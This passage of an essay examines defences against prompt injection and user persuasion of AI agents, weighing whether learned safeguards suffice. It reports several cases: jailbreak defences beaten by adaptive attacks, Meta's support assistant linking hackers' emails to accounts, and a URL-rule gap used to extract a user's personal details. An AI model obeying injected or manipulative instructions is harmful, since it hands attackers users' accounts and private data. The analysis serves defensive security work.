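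Auto mode also scans incoming content for injected instructions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in 129 browser scenarios, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without auto mode and never with it. In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode.

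Layering defences can be very effective. If the model falls for 3.7% of attacks and the action classifier misses 11% of the resulting actions, roughly 0.4% get through, even before counting the scan of incoming content. This estimate assumes that the layers fail independently, but an attack that makes a harmful action look like part of the user's task may fool the model and the classifier for the same reason. Nasr and colleagues found that their adaptive attacks still worked against combinations of detectors.

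Later in August the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code with Opus 5 that he said worked 80% of the time despite auto mode. In a few runs Claude noticed the harmful program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. Willison later accepted a reader's point that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model ran code in an environment the attacker had prepared and never followed a malicious instruction. The result therefore does not contradict the 720 failed attempts, although such an attack can still compromise a user's computer.

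### When the user does the persuading

Most of these defences do not protect against a user who flatters the model or claims to be an expert, because the persuasion is ordinary language from the person whose instructions the model is supposed to follow. There is no foreign instruction to mark or detect, and ranking instructions by source gives the user's words the same authority they would have had anyway. CaMeL's planner would treat a persuasive request from the user as trusted. These defences help against persuasion only when it comes from someone other than the user, such as a stranger whose email begs an agent for help.

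When the user is the attacker, developers have to rely on refusal training and checks on what the user requests. The closest evidence on how well these resist persuasion comes from Nasr and colleagues' tests of two jailbreak defences. RPO adds a system prompt optimised to prevent harmful answers, and adaptive attacks got past it at least 96% of the time. Circuit Breakers trains the model against jailbreaks, and adaptive attacks got past it every time. The attacks could use any wording that worked, so these figures don't measure the success rate of persuasion specifically.

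One advantage of checking a model's answer is that a separate classifier can judge it without reading any flattery in the prompt. Flattery may affect whether the model explains how to make a drug, but it does not change what the explanation contains. The drawback is that the check also blocks legitimate requests on the same subjects, such as a chemist's. Cheung and Yang's warm but calming conversations suggest that training could also be improved.

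When a user asks for an action rather than an answer, ordinary software can check the request. In June 2026 Willison discussed reports that hackers had taken over prominent Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to link a new email address to them. The hackers hardly had to persuade the assistant, because it could complete an account recovery by itself. If the recovery tool had required proof of ownership through the address already on file, the hackers' persuasiveness would not have mattered.

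### Whether the problem can be solved

Willison and David C hold that developers should design systems on the assumption that prompt injection will sometimes succeed. Willison (2025) rejected the argument that a defence which works 99% of the time is good enough. Parameterised queries always stop SQL injection when programmers use them correctly, and a programmer who makes a mistake can fix it and restore full protection. A 99% defence gives no comparable protection against an attacker who keeps trying.

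David C made a similar case that December, partly by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, which was described in the 1990s but peaked around 2010, after developers had built unprotected databases into many websites. He fears the same will happen with language models, and warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

Anthropic's staff are more optimistic. In July 2026 Boris Cherny wrote that Opus 5 was "very hard to prompt inject successfully". Cat Wu said of Claude Code that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack", and Thariq Shihipar joked that the announcement about auto mode should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". The trifecta is Willison's term for an agent that has private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. On this view, a model that rarely follows injected instructions, combined with scans of its inputs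 and checks on its actions, reduces the risk enough to manage it like any other.

Attack success rates have fallen, but they depend on the test. The Decoder reports that the attack success rate after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Opus 5 did worse on the newer version of the benchmark and far worse against Gray Swan's stronger attacker.

The two sides' positions overlap. Willison wrote in June 2026 that the way developers train their models appears to make attacks much harder, though he still advised against any system in which an injection could do irreversible damage. He also agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and its Lockdown Mode is the kind of containment Willison recommends.

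Containment can fail too. In July 2026 Willison described a gap in a fixed rule about which web addresses Claude could visit. The researcher Ayush Paul used it to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed the gap by tightening the rule. This fits Willison's argument, since engineers could find and fix the mistake, which nobody can do with a model's general tendency to be fooled. But it also shows that a rule described as certain can still contain mistakes that need revision.

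There is still dispute over whether learned safeguards are enough when nothing else would prevent a fooled model from causing serious harm. Suppose one injection in 10,000 succeeds. A small firm whose agent reads 300 malicious invoices a year would have about a 3% chance of falling for at least one, and it might recover the money. If 100,000 agents with access to medical records read the same poisoned page, about ten would obey it, and any records they leaked could not be recalled. Layered safeguards may be reasonable for the firm, but Willison and David C have the better case that learned safeguards are not enough to protect the medical records.
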